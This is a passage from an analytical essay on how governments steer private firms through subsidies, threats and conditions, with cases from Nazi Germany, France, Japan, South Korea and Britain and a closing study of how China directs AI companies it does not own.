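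Hayes objects that Buchheim and Scherner looked mainly at how firms responded to the government's projects and neglected the projects it blocked. This gap is serious because a company compares an offer with its best alternative, and a government that controls building materials can make a mediocre offer attractive by removing the alternatives. In the participation condition, C includes the profit a firm gives up elsewhere. The German state had reduced that profit, so it could pay less for compliance.

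Some managers did not need to be threatened. From 1938 to 1945 Degussa tried to restrain the spending and debts of its wholly owned subsidiary, the Auergesellschaft. It failed because the subsidiary's managers, like the division heads at IG Farben, had state support, which came from their customer, the defence ministry. The state had gained influence over a company's investment by winning over some of its managers, more with money than with fear. Hayes describes such firms as "indirectly socialized", a term that Buchheim rejects.

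### What direction achieved and cost

By 1938 German firms chose less than 40 per cent of industrial investment themselves. The state had redirected a great deal of money, but this figure does not show whether it used payments or threats.

The Göring works employed more than half a million people by 1941. They were commercially inefficient from the start, because their original purpose was to use ore that private companies had rejected as too expensive. According to Temin, Göring also founded them to hold down private firms' prices through competition and to make his threats of nationalisation more credible. Some of the state's spending on the works therefore served, in effect, to frighten other companies.

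Aircraft production went better. *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) uses annual audits of seven companies that made up about half of the industry. Historians usually credit the wartime growth of German arms production to Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942. His reputation rests partly on a general switch from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts in May 1942. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the firm's actual costs plus a percentage, so a firm that spends more earns more. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price in advance, and the firm keeps at least part of whatever it saves.

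The aircraft companies had worked under fixed-price contracts since 1937, well before Speer's reform. Value added per production worker grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 per cent in 1940 and by 6 per cent in 1941. Under Speer it grew by less than 4 per cent a year. At the three firms with available data, the average labour needed to build one Ju 88 bomber fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941.

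Most of this improvement probably came from practice. Workers get faster at a complicated task as they repeat it, especially at first. In 1938 the government had told aircraft makers to concentrate on a few types, which gave workers long production runs in which to learn. A later version of the study, *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010), concludes that productivity grew mainly because of learning and the use of outside suppliers. Fixed prices gave firms a reason to pursue both, but the study cannot separate the effect of the contracts from the effect of practice. The economist Alchian found the same kind of learning among American aircraft makers during the war, so it did not depend on dictatorship.

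Output also rose because the industry got bigger. Before 1941 the seven firms' workforce grew an average of 24.5 per cent a year, and their plant and equipment 18.3 per cent.

The aircraft industry is a weak example of a state steering private companies, because the state owned at least part of Junkers, Heinkel, Arado and Weser, four of the seven firms in the 2005 study. Junkers also acted as a state agency for the Ju 88, with the right to allocate materials and labour to the other producers and direct their production decisions. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how to write contracts and organise production than for deciding who should own the factories.

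Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg shows how government direction could hurt a firm's productivity. In 1940 it had the highest labour productivity of the seven companies. The government then told it to stop building its own bomber and make wings for the Ju 88, moved it to a different bomber in 1942, and later switched it to assembling fighters. Each of the first two changes made old machines useless and forced workers to learn new tasks. By 1942 Heinkel had fallen behind five of the other six companies.

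### What the bargain rested on

The German contracts worked under political conditions that a constitutional state could not reproduce. Industrialists had no independent court to protect them, so Göring could use the sabotage laws as a bargaining tool. The regime had destroyed the independent trade unions in 1933, so companies could demand longer hours with little risk of a strike. At Junkers, the effective working week rose from 53 hours in 1938/39 to 58 in 1940/41, according to Budraß and colleagues.

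The regime's respect for private property did not extend to Jews. Stallbaumer describes how Flick acquired coal mines from two businesses belonging to the Petschek family. In January 1938 Göring authorised Flick to negotiate for both. The Julius Petschek group was trying to sell its assets to a British-American holding company. Its American negotiator demanded payment in foreign currency, and the talks stalled because Göring had ruled that out. By late May, as persecution intensified, the negotiator had halved the price but still wanted foreign currency, and Göring let Flick pay in dollars.

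The Ignaz Petschek group refused to sell. A committee of officials from several ministries then searched for a legal way to take its property, and eventually used alleged tax violations as a pretext. For several months the committee hesitated to confiscate the mines outright, because its members feared that the public would think the state was anti-capitalist and that foreign and "aryan" investors would sue. They valued other owners' confidence and tried to preserve it while robbing the Petscheks.

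Flick himself was less secure than he had hoped. He had to offer the Göring works part of his own hard coal holdings in exchange for some of the Ignaz Petschek mines. As war approached, the state threatened to expropriate the coal without compensation. He eventually received part of the Petschek property, but on terms that disappointed him.

Banks also joined in dispossessing Jewish owners, partly because they profited from financing the purchases. According to Hayes, they also feared that the government would set up its own company to do the job. If that company succeeded, it would strengthen the case for state enterprise, and if it failed, it might damage businesses that were often the banks' customers.

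During the war, arms producers also came to depend on people the state forced to work. Budraß and colleagues found that concentration camp prisoners rose from 11 per cent of production workers at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant in September 1942 to 53 per cent in March 1944. Heinkel was an extreme case. At Junkers in September 1943, prisoners of war and camp prisoners made up only about 2 per cent of employees, but foreign civilian workers made up more than a third. A company that accepted a government order in these years could expect the government to help it find labour, and the prisoners and deported workers suffered for it.

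### If the state has to obey the law

If Buchheim and Scherner are right, firms complied mainly because of the subsidies and guarantees, which a government bound by law could also offer. It would probably have to pay more than the Nazi government did. German companies faced capped dividends, closed import markets and rationed building materials, so they had few better uses for their money. A frontier lab that can raise private capital and sell its models worldwide has many alternatives, and the government would have to match their returns.

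On Temin's reading, a government today could copy much less. If firms accepted the contracts because the state could take their property whenever it disapproved of how they used it, a government that must justify a seizure in court and pay full compensation lacks the main source of that state's bargaining power. It could still sign similar contracts, but it should not expect firms to comply as readily.

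Hayes's evidence seems to me the most persuasive on large companies, and it points to a mixed answer.

Steel companies gave in to threats of confiscation and prison in 1937, which a lawful government cannot use. But an elected government could also do much of what executives feared, such as fund a competitor, give a permit to another company, or deal directly, as a customer, with an ambitious division of their own company. Courts can limit these methods too, but they do not rule them out.

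Fear of competitors also made the German companies IG Farben and Degussa build sooner than they would have chosen to, which suited a government in a hurry to rearm. A frontier lab afraid of losing official support to a rival might protect its model weights better if the government made that a condition of support. But the same fear would give the lab a reason to release its next model faster, and a government that wanted a slower release would need another way to get it.

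## How did subsidies with conditions work in France, Japan and South Korea?

After the Second World War, France and Japan steered private companies with several of the tools Nazi Germany had used, including cheap credit, import licences and state orders. Both countries had elected governments and working courts, so a director who refused an official request did not risk prison. South Korea used similar tools and provides the best measurements of their effects, but it is a less reassuring precedent because it was a dictatorship during its main industrial drive in the 1970s.

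### Plans and credit in France

The French government created a planning commission in 1946 under Jean Monnet. The commission set investment targets for a few basic industries, such as coal, electricity, steel and cement, but it could not order a private company to meet them.

Part of the influence of Monnet's commission in France came from sharing information. A steelmaker will not build a mill for car bodies unless carmakers are going to expand, which they will not do unless they can get the steel. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a research review by Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), calls this a coordination failure. In principle a government can solve it without a subsidy by bringing the firms together and asking them to commit to investing at the same time. It can also guarantee the investments. If it has understood the problem correctly, it will never have to pay, because each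 investment makes the others profitable. Monnet's commission did something similar through committees of managers, trade unionists and officials, who compared their forecasts for each industry.

The state also used credit to support the plan. It had nationalised the central bank and the largest deposit banks in 1945. A company that wanted a cheap long-term loan applied to the Treasury or a public lender, where officials considered whether the project fitted the plan. Officials also had some influence over ordinary bank loans. A bank that made a loan lasting several years could exchange it for cash at the central bank only if a public lender had approved the loan beforehand, so banks preferred projects that officials liked. Firms could legally ignore the plan, but they then had to find their own funding, which was hard because France's capital market was small.

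France grew quickly under this system, but so did West Germany and Italy, which had no comparable plan. Individual projects are more informative, and two computing projects had very different results.

In the mid-1960s the American company General Electric took control of Bull, the main French computer maker, and the US government held up exports of powerful computers that France wanted for nuclear weapons research. The French government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, under which it merged smaller private firms into a new company, CII, subsidised it, and told public bodies to favour its machines. CII's first large computer was an American design built under licence, so France gained a domestic supplier but not a competitive French computer. IBM still led the French market. In 1975 the government gave up on keeping CII independent and merged it into the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull.

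CII's sales were a poor measure of how good its computers were, because many of its customers had been told to buy them. Officials also had no other French company to turn to if CII did badly, and ending support for it would have meant abandoning the policy.

The Minitel was more successful. In the early 1980s the state telephone administration began giving subscribers a small terminal, at first as a replacement for the printed directory. It ran the network and bought the terminals from private manufacturers, but left most of the services to other companies. From 1984 it charged users by the minute on their telephone bills and passed part of the money to the companies whose services they used, so a company that nobody used earned nothing. By the mid-1990s France had more than six million terminals and over 20,000 services, including banking, train tickets and erotic chat.

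The Minitel got much of France online a decade early, but it never sold well abroad, and the internet eventually replaced it. It relied on a public monopoly over the telephone network, so it is only partly an example of the state directing private firms.

### Japan's industry ministry

Until 1964 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) controlled the foreign currency that companies needed for imports, much as Schacht's agencies had done in Germany. A firm that wanted foreign ore, machinery or patents needed MITI's approval, and the ministry could ask for something in return. In 1960, for example, it let IBM manufacture computers in Japan only after IBM agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors at a limited royalty.

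MITI also recommended projects to the Japan Development Bank, a state lender. Private banks treated its loans as a sign of official support and became more willing to lend to the same companies. Separately, the Bank of Japan told the large commercial banks how much they could lend, a practice known as window guidance.

Much of MITI's influence was informal. Its officials asked companies to cut output, postpone building a plant or merge, a practice called administrative guidance. These requests often had no legal force, but a company that refused would need the same officials' approval for its next import licence. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal rejected MITI's request to cut steel production. MITI threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave in.

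Honda defied MITI more successfully than Sumitomo did. In the early 1960s MITI wanted to limit the number of Japanese carmakers and backed a bill to give itself stronger powers over the industry. Honda, then a motorcycle company, started selling cars in 1963 anyway, and the bill failed in parliament. Honda could enter the car market without MITI's help, whereas Sumitomo needed imported coal to make steel, and MITI could block those imports. Mosk, an economist at the University of Victoria, notes that Japan largely left investment in manufacturing capacity to the private sector.

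### Which Japanese industries got help?

Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, found that a disproportionate amount of government support went to sectors with low growth and to sectors with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs less than doubles the output. This was nearly the reverse of what many American observers believed in the 1980s, which was that MITI had moved money out of declining industries and into the industries of the future. Beason and Weinstein also found no evidence that the support had raised productivity.

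Beason and Weinstein measured how far each sector's treatment differed from the average in a given year, because a cheap loan that every industry can get gives investors no reason to move from one industry to another (Pinkovskiy 2008, *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*). They then checked whether better treatment preceded faster productivity growth one and five years later, and repeated the calculation with each sector left out in turn, in case one unusual industry was responsible for the result. Labour and capital flowed into the favoured sectors, but productivity and output tended to grow more slowly there. Politically influential sectors received much of the help.

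Pinkovskiy repeated the exercise for the 1990s and again found no robust association between support and growth. Some of the support was concentrated in particular sectors. Electricity, gas and water companies got a share of their borrowing from the Development Bank that was 81 percentage points above the average for all sectors. Mining received by far the largest tax breaks while its output was shrinking.

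These results suggest that Japanese officials could move resources, but not that they moved them to the right places. Juhász and colleagues think even the second half of this conclusion goes too far, because a negative correlation between subsidies and growth is also what a competent government would produce. In their model, an industry's growth is

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s).

A is the growth the industry could achieve if markets worked perfectly, and θ is the share of that growth lost to a market failure, such as firms not investing in know-how that their competitors would copy. The subsidy s, between 0 and 1, makes up part of that loss. The last term is the cost of running the subsidy, which rises faster and faster as the subsidy grows.

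Suppose A is 10 per cent and the cost is 5s² percentage points. The best subsidy then happens to equal θ. Two industries with different market failures would look like this:

| | Mild market failure (θ = 0.2) | Severe market failure (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without a subsidy | 8% | 4% |
| Best subsidy | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Growth with that subsidy | 8.2% | 5.8% |

The larger subsidy added 1.8 points of growth, but the industry that received it still grew more slowly than the industry that received a third as much. Someone who could see only the last two rows might therefore conclude that subsidies do harm. A government that only wanted to reward its friends could produce the same pattern by giving favoured industries too much and slowing their growth, so the correlation alone doesn't show which kind of government gave the subsidies.

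The objection weakens Beason and Weinstein's conclusion about the effects of Japanese policy more than their finding about who received support. Their evidence that influential sectors did especially well also makes the flattering explanation less likely. At the very least, MITI was not consistently backing Japan's fastest-growing industries.

### South Korea's export loans

General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, and his government soon took control of the commercial banks. It wanted exports because the country was poor and needed foreign currency. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) says that firms in the 1960s received credit subsidies and tax incentives on condition that they met explicit export targets.

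In South Korea, a manufacturer with an order from abroad could borrow cheaply to fill it and import the materials it needed duty-free. Officials compared the manufacturer's exports with its target. If it did well, it could expect more credit, and if it fell short, it risked losing support to companies that exported more. The government did not need to predict whether wigs or plywood would sell. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, counts at least 38 export incentives before 1973 and cites earlier research finding that they applied almost uniformly across industries.

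Mazzucato and Rodrik cite the economist Alice Amsden, who argued in 1989 that industrial policy could succeed only if the state disciplined private companies in this way. They describe the specific targets and criteria of the 1970s programme as unclear, although the government closely monitored firms' investments and exports.

The South Korean state could use its power to withdraw credit against companies that displeased the president, as well as those that missed their export targets. In 1985, under Park's successor Chun Doo-hwan, the banks stopped supporting Kukje, one of the country's largest conglomerates, and it was broken up. Its chairman had reportedly given too little money to causes connected with the president. In 1993, after the country had become a democracy, South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that the government's intervention had been unconstitutional.

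### The heavy industry drive of 1973–79

In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would no longer directly defend its Asian allies. South Korea faced a well-armed North and had no arms industry. Park assumed dictatorial powers in late 1972, and in January 1973 he announced a drive to build up six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. These sectors would supply an arms industry and produce exports.

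Foreign lenders had doubted that such industries could succeed. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a steel mill, arguing that South Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

Lane reports that the government's subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, with interest rates on average five percentage points below those of ordinary loans. Firms in the chosen industries could also pick one of three tax breaks: a five-year tax holiday, a credit worth 8 per cent of their investment in machinery, or faster write-offs. They were exempt from up to 100 per cent of import duties. In exchange, the government wanted heavy industry to provide half of the country's exports by 1980.

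Lane estimated the effect by comparing industries named in the drive's laws with other manufacturing industries, before and after 1973. If a targeted industry tripled its output while the others doubled theirs, the estimated effect would be a factor of 1.5. The comparison is fair only if the two groups, which grew at similar rates from 1967 to 1972, would have continued to do so without the drive.

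After 1973, output in the targeted industries averaged about 2.3 times what the comparison predicts when Lane used finely divided industries, and about 1.8 times when he used broader ones. Labour productivity rose by at least 15 per cent more than in other industries. Targeted products also became 10 percentage points more likely to reach a comparative advantage, that is, to make up a larger share of South Korea's exports than of the world's. Investment in the other industries did not fall, and industries that bought steel, chemicals and other inputs from the targeted ones also grew.

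The gains lasted after the government began to dismantle the incentives, following Park's assassination in October 1979. Some gains appeared only after that, so a review in 1978 would have missed them. The evidence is weaker on efficiency than on output. In the 1980s, plants in the targeted industries were 0 to 6 per cent more productive than others once Lane accounted for their labour and capital.

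Park's planners might have picked industries that were about to grow quickly anyway. They modelled their plan closely on Japan's earlier one, so they had some idea of what could work. Lane replies that foreign lenders expected these industries to fail, and he gets similar results when he compares them with the same industries in other countries. This evidence makes it likely that the drive caused much of the growth. But the study compares whole industries, so it cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of any conditions.

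The World Bank has changed its mind about such policies. Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at a Harvard project on economic policy, recalls that in 1993 the bank said selective interventions "generally did not work". In its 2026 report, the bank says that advice now has little practical value, and estimates that South Korea's industrial drive made the country's GDP about 3 per cent larger each year in the long run.

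Other recent research is also more favourable to industrial policy than earlier work was. Juhász and colleagues find that recent studies, which take more care to separate cause from correlation, typically show industrial policy shifting resources in the direction the government wanted. They warn that a policy can be effective in this sense and still cost more than it is worth. They think South Korea's drive was "almost certainly exceptionally effective". A study of steel policies across many countries found that in developing countries the industries that buy steel exported less, the opposite of what happened in South Korea.

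### What the successes had in common

Exports were a good target because the government did not have to judge the product. Foreign customers spent their own money, and customs offices counted the shipments. A Korean company could still game its target by selling abroad at a loss and charging more at home, but it could not persuade foreigners to keep buying bad ships. The minutes that Minitel users paid for had some of the same advantage, whereas CII could satisfy its sponsor without attracting many customers who were free to buy elsewhere. AI safety has no obvious equivalent to export sales as a measure.

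The firms that complied also needed something only the state could give them. When half of a country's credit requires official approval, a company that loses that approval may have nowhere else to borrow. In terms of the participation condition, the state could offer a large S and then withdraw it. Honda's entry into the car market shows that officials have much less power over a company that doesn't need their support. A frontier lab that can raise money from private investors is in this respect more like Honda than Sumitomo Metal.

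The threat to withdraw support also has to be believable. Juhász and colleagues argue that governments do not need to be good at picking winners as long as they can "let losers go". The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to both Tesla and Solyndra, a maker of solar cells. Tesla's success could justify a few failures, but the government kept backing Solyndra long after it was clear that the company would not be viable. Juhász and colleagues recommend preventing this with clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an explicit procedure for ending support.

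South Korea's government found it harder to withdraw support from firms as they grew. Its subsidies helped build the chaebols, family-controlled conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai, and it offered rescue packages to those in financial trouble. Mazzucato and Rodrik report critics' view that the government and the chaebols became dependent on each other. A government that relies on one or two AI labs for its own work could end up in the same position.

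Competition made these conditions easier to enforce. If one Korean shipbuilder missed its target while another met it, officials could tell that the world market was probably not to blame, and they could redirect credit to the other firm. French officials could not make this comparison for CII or redirect its credit to a rival.

These governments were also catching up with richer countries, so they could see roughly what a successful steel or car industry looked like. The NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* points out that the standard examples of good conditions all come from East Asia, and that people debating such conditions give too little attention to technological uncertainty. Officials who direct a frontier lab have no plan from a more advanced country to copy.

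### Conditions that held and conditions that didn't

Mazzucato and Rodrik use "conditionality" in a narrow sense. If a government subsidises exports and firms export more, the firms have only done more of what they are paid to do. A condition requires a firm to do something extra that it would normally regard as a cost, such as training workers or cutting emissions.

They classify conditions by asking four questions. What behaviour does the government want? It might want affordable access to a product, a change in the direction of the firm's work, a share of the profits, or their reinvestment. Are the terms fixed, or can the firm negotiate them? How do the two sides divide the risks and rewards? And how will anyone measure and check compliance? Two British programmes give quite different answers:

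| | Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, 2020 | Regional Selective Assistance grants |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Access: no profit during the pandemic | Direction: jobs in poorer areas |
| Terms | Fixed | Negotiated for each project |
| Risk | The state paid even if the vaccine failed | The state paid part of the investment |
| Checks | A project manager from each side | Instalments tied to targets, with yearly visits |

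The vaccine's developers kept the condition attached to their British funding. The government committed £65.5 million and ordered 100 million doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. In return, Oxford University and AstraZeneca agreed to charge only what it cost to make and distribute during the pandemic. By April 2022 AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied more than 2.6 billion doses to over 170 countries, at a much lower price than the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Buyers could compare the price with competitors' prices, but outsiders have a harder time checking the costs behind it because the government has published only an edited version of the contract. The promise covered only the pandemic, which had no fixed end date. Vaccitech, the Oxford spin-off that co-owned the technology, was already earning royalties on doses sold in the last quarter of 2021.

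A firm applying for a regional grant had to explain what the money would add to its existing plans, and it received most of the grant only as it met targets for jobs or investment. Mazzucato and Rodrik cite a 2019 study by Criscuolo and colleagues, which used changes in European Union rules to compare areas that became eligible for more or less support. It found that raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 per cent. The effect came mostly from smaller firms, while larger ones took the money without changing their operations much.

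Italy had a similar problem with Law 488/92, under which it spent nearly €26 billion on 77,000 investment projects between 1996 and 2007. An early study suggested that firms were using the subsidies to bring forward investments they had already planned. Later studies found lasting gains in investment and employment, but also that giving politicians less discretion over which projects to fund would have made the programme cost much less.

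Mazzucato and Rodrik also warn that a long list of detailed conditions can stifle innovation, and they prefer setting a clear goal and letting the firm choose the method. That advice does not solve the problem with the British grants, which had a clear goal. A large company could probably reach its target with jobs it would have created anyway, and an inspector who counted them would have found nothing wrong. A frontier lab could likewise accept public money for safety tests it had already decided to run.

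## How does China direct AI companies it does not own?

China is the largest present-day case of a state directing AI developers that it mostly does not own. Private founders or shareholders control DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance, whose models compete with American ones. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, calls this approach "state steering". It argues that Beijing has little reason to seize a lab, because it already has many other ways to influence one and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make the lab valuable.

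Published laws and notices describe some of these methods, but others, including most of the pressure over travel and chips, are known only from news reports citing unnamed sources.

### Shares, board seats and party members

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a public body sets up and partly finances, expecting private investors to add the rest. The public body has a say in where the money goes and may favour certain industries or companies in its own city. A company that doesn't need the money can ignore the public body's preferences.

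Golden shares give the state a say in a company for much less money. In 2021 a firm owned by several state bodies, including a fund of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which let it appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that the regulator's fund had taken a similar stake in an Alibaba media business. The other two directors at the ByteDance subsidiary can outvote the state's appointee, but the appointee hears about plans early and can warn them how the regulator will react. Company registers record the stakes, but most of what outsiders know about the directors' role comes from the press. Both companies run large media platforms, so the stakes probably have more to do with what the platforms publish than with how the companies train AI models.

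The Communist Party also has members inside private firms. Its constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. The party committee in a state-owned company decides major questions, but a party organisation in a private company has weaker formal duties. It carries out party policy, and it guides and supervises the firm in obeying the law. It can pass on instructions and report back to officials, but it has no legal vote on whether to release a model.

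### Permission to release, sell and travel

The strictest published control applies just before a product reaches the public. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

A technical standard from 2024, which has since become a national standard, sets out the assessment. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set of questions, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses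 everything sensitive.

Registration can keep a service off the Chinese market, but it does not cover a model that a lab uses only internally. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that offers no service to the public.

Officials can also block a company's sale to a foreign buyer. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore. China's commerce ministry opened a review, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase. The Financial Times reported that two of the founders could not leave China during the review.

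On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries extended this control to technology transfers. Their notice, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but the notice immediately required companies to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or coming under foreign ownership or control.

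Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays the draft's thresholds for large models from a social media account linked to state television. A model meets them if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, has more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Six days after the notice, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration.

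Travel limits are harder to document. Chinese law lets ministries stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other press reports said some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. If these reports are right, the limits keep knowledge in China and make it harder for an engineer who dislikes a government order to take a job abroad.

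### Cheap computing and pressure over chips

Local governments subsidise the computing power that AI companies need. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres running on Chinese chips. Data centres running on chips from the American company Nvidia did not qualify. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so the discount partly offsets the extra cost of using them.

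Officials have also reportedly given companies direct instructions. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.

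American policy makes Chinese labs more dependent on what their own government can offer. In November 2026, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot gave up a plan to remotely use advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre because the US government had just announced a rule against such access. Rationing similarly made Degussa dependent on German officials, but in Moonshot's case a rival government removed the alternative.

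Moonshot also needs money. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company has considered selling shares in both cities. Chinese regulators have to approve such a listing, which gives officials another opportunity to ask for something.

### Do Chinese firms want the state as an investor?

If private firms welcomed state money, the government could attach conditions to it and expect the best firms to accept. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested how welcome state money is in Chinese venture capital and private equity. In this market, investors supply the money and fund managers choose which young companies to put it into. The government is the majority owner of about half the investors.

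The experiment took place in late 2019 with Zero2IPO, the industry's leading data provider. It invited 1,600 fund management firms, and 688 took part. Each rated 20 invented investors on a scale from 1 to 10. The profiles combined typical details chosen at random, such as the investor's size and headquarters, and many included a sentence about government ties. Because the details were random, investors with ties were on average no larger or better located than the others. Managers were told to assume that each investor already wanted to work with them. They had a reason to answer honestly, since Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

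The average rating was 6.4. Government ties changed it as follows:

| Investor's ties | Who gave the rating | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any level of government | All managers | −0.114 |
| Central government | All managers | −0.327 |
| Provincial government | All managers | −0.112 |
| Local government | All managers | +0.105 (could be chance) |
| Any level of government | Private managers | −0.173 |
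| Any level of government | Managers with state owners | +0.016 (could be chance) |

The dislike was strongest among the private managers with the best investment record. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid government ties. This figure is rough, and less informative than the pattern across the rows, because they had to convert rating points into money using managers' preference for larger investors. The effect is also small, at a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale.

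In a follow-up survey in 2021, 361 of the managers ranked interference in investment decisions as the main drawback of government investors and help from local government as the main advantage, which fits the better rating for local ties. In contrast, 312 other investors rated hypothetical fund managers about 0.65 points higher if they already had government money. State backing can therefore attract private capital even though the managers would rather do without it.

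These answers came from fund managers, not AI labs, and predate the current race for chips. But if leading labs feel the same way, the government will have trouble steering them through funding alone. The labs with the most capable, and possibly most dangerous, models would find it easiest to raise money elsewhere.

### DeepSeek and the price of chips

DeepSeek began with very little connection to the state. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Officials took a close interest once its R1 model became famous worldwide in January 2025. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang that month, and in February President Xi Jinping received him and other entrepreneurs in Beijing.

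In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for the less demanding task of running the finished model. According to the newspaper, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned release in May, although preparing the data also took longer than expected.

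If the account is accurate, officials pressured one of China's best labs in order to build a domestic chip industry, and unintentionally slowed the lab down. Their request seems to have been softer than an order, since DeepSeek was able to return to Nvidia.

In 2026, DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the deal left its founder, Liang Wenfeng, in control. Every investor except China's national AI fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang held, give up its votes and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. These terms come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information.

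A second round in October 2026 raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $16 billion. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied 27 per cent of it, compared with 2 per cent of the first round. Their share of the two rounds combined was about 19 per cent, which implies that the first round raised roughly 50 billion yuan. The national AI fund's 1 billion would then have been nearly all the state money in that round. The fund still avoided conditions that the internet company Tencent accepted on an investment ten times as large. It kept its vote but did not gain the veto that a golden share would give it. Even so, this shows that a state investor could get better terms than a much larger private investor.

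DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round while still raising it, partly because chips had become expensive. Within four months the price of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what it cost in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case investors lost their enthusiasm for AI.

As one would expect from the experiment, a successful private company took little state money at first and more when it needed a great deal of capital. Another possible explanation is that state investors became keener to join after seeing the first round. Liang is still in charge, but several of his shareholders now answer to the government.

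### What the direction has been for

Chinese officials use these powers for several goals, and the penalty for ignoring them varies widely.

| Goal | Main instrument | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Political control of content | Test and registration before public release | It cannot launch the service |
| Making AI content recognisable | Labelling rules, in force since September 2025 | Sanctions |
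| Self-sufficiency in chips | Power discounts and purchasing instructions | Higher bills, exclusion from state-funded projects |
| Wide use of AI | The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 | Little directly, because the targets bind officials |
| Preventing catastrophe | Safety frameworks, planned standards, export limits | Refusal of some export licences |

The AI Plus plan calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials can measure progress toward these targets, just as they can count the answers in a content test. China has published no equally definite target for preventing a catastrophe.

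Enforcement has followed the same priorities. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration sanctioned several apps over labels, including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI. In July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes the benchmark's concerns as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

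Chinese officials have also addressed the larger risks. The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers the loss of human control over AI and its misuse to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it is guidance and has no penalties of its own. Mills reports that a third version, from September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models. In the same month, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

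The courts could also put some pressure on developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a software model is liable only if the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives a lab some reason to take precautions, but only against harm that leaves someone able to sue.

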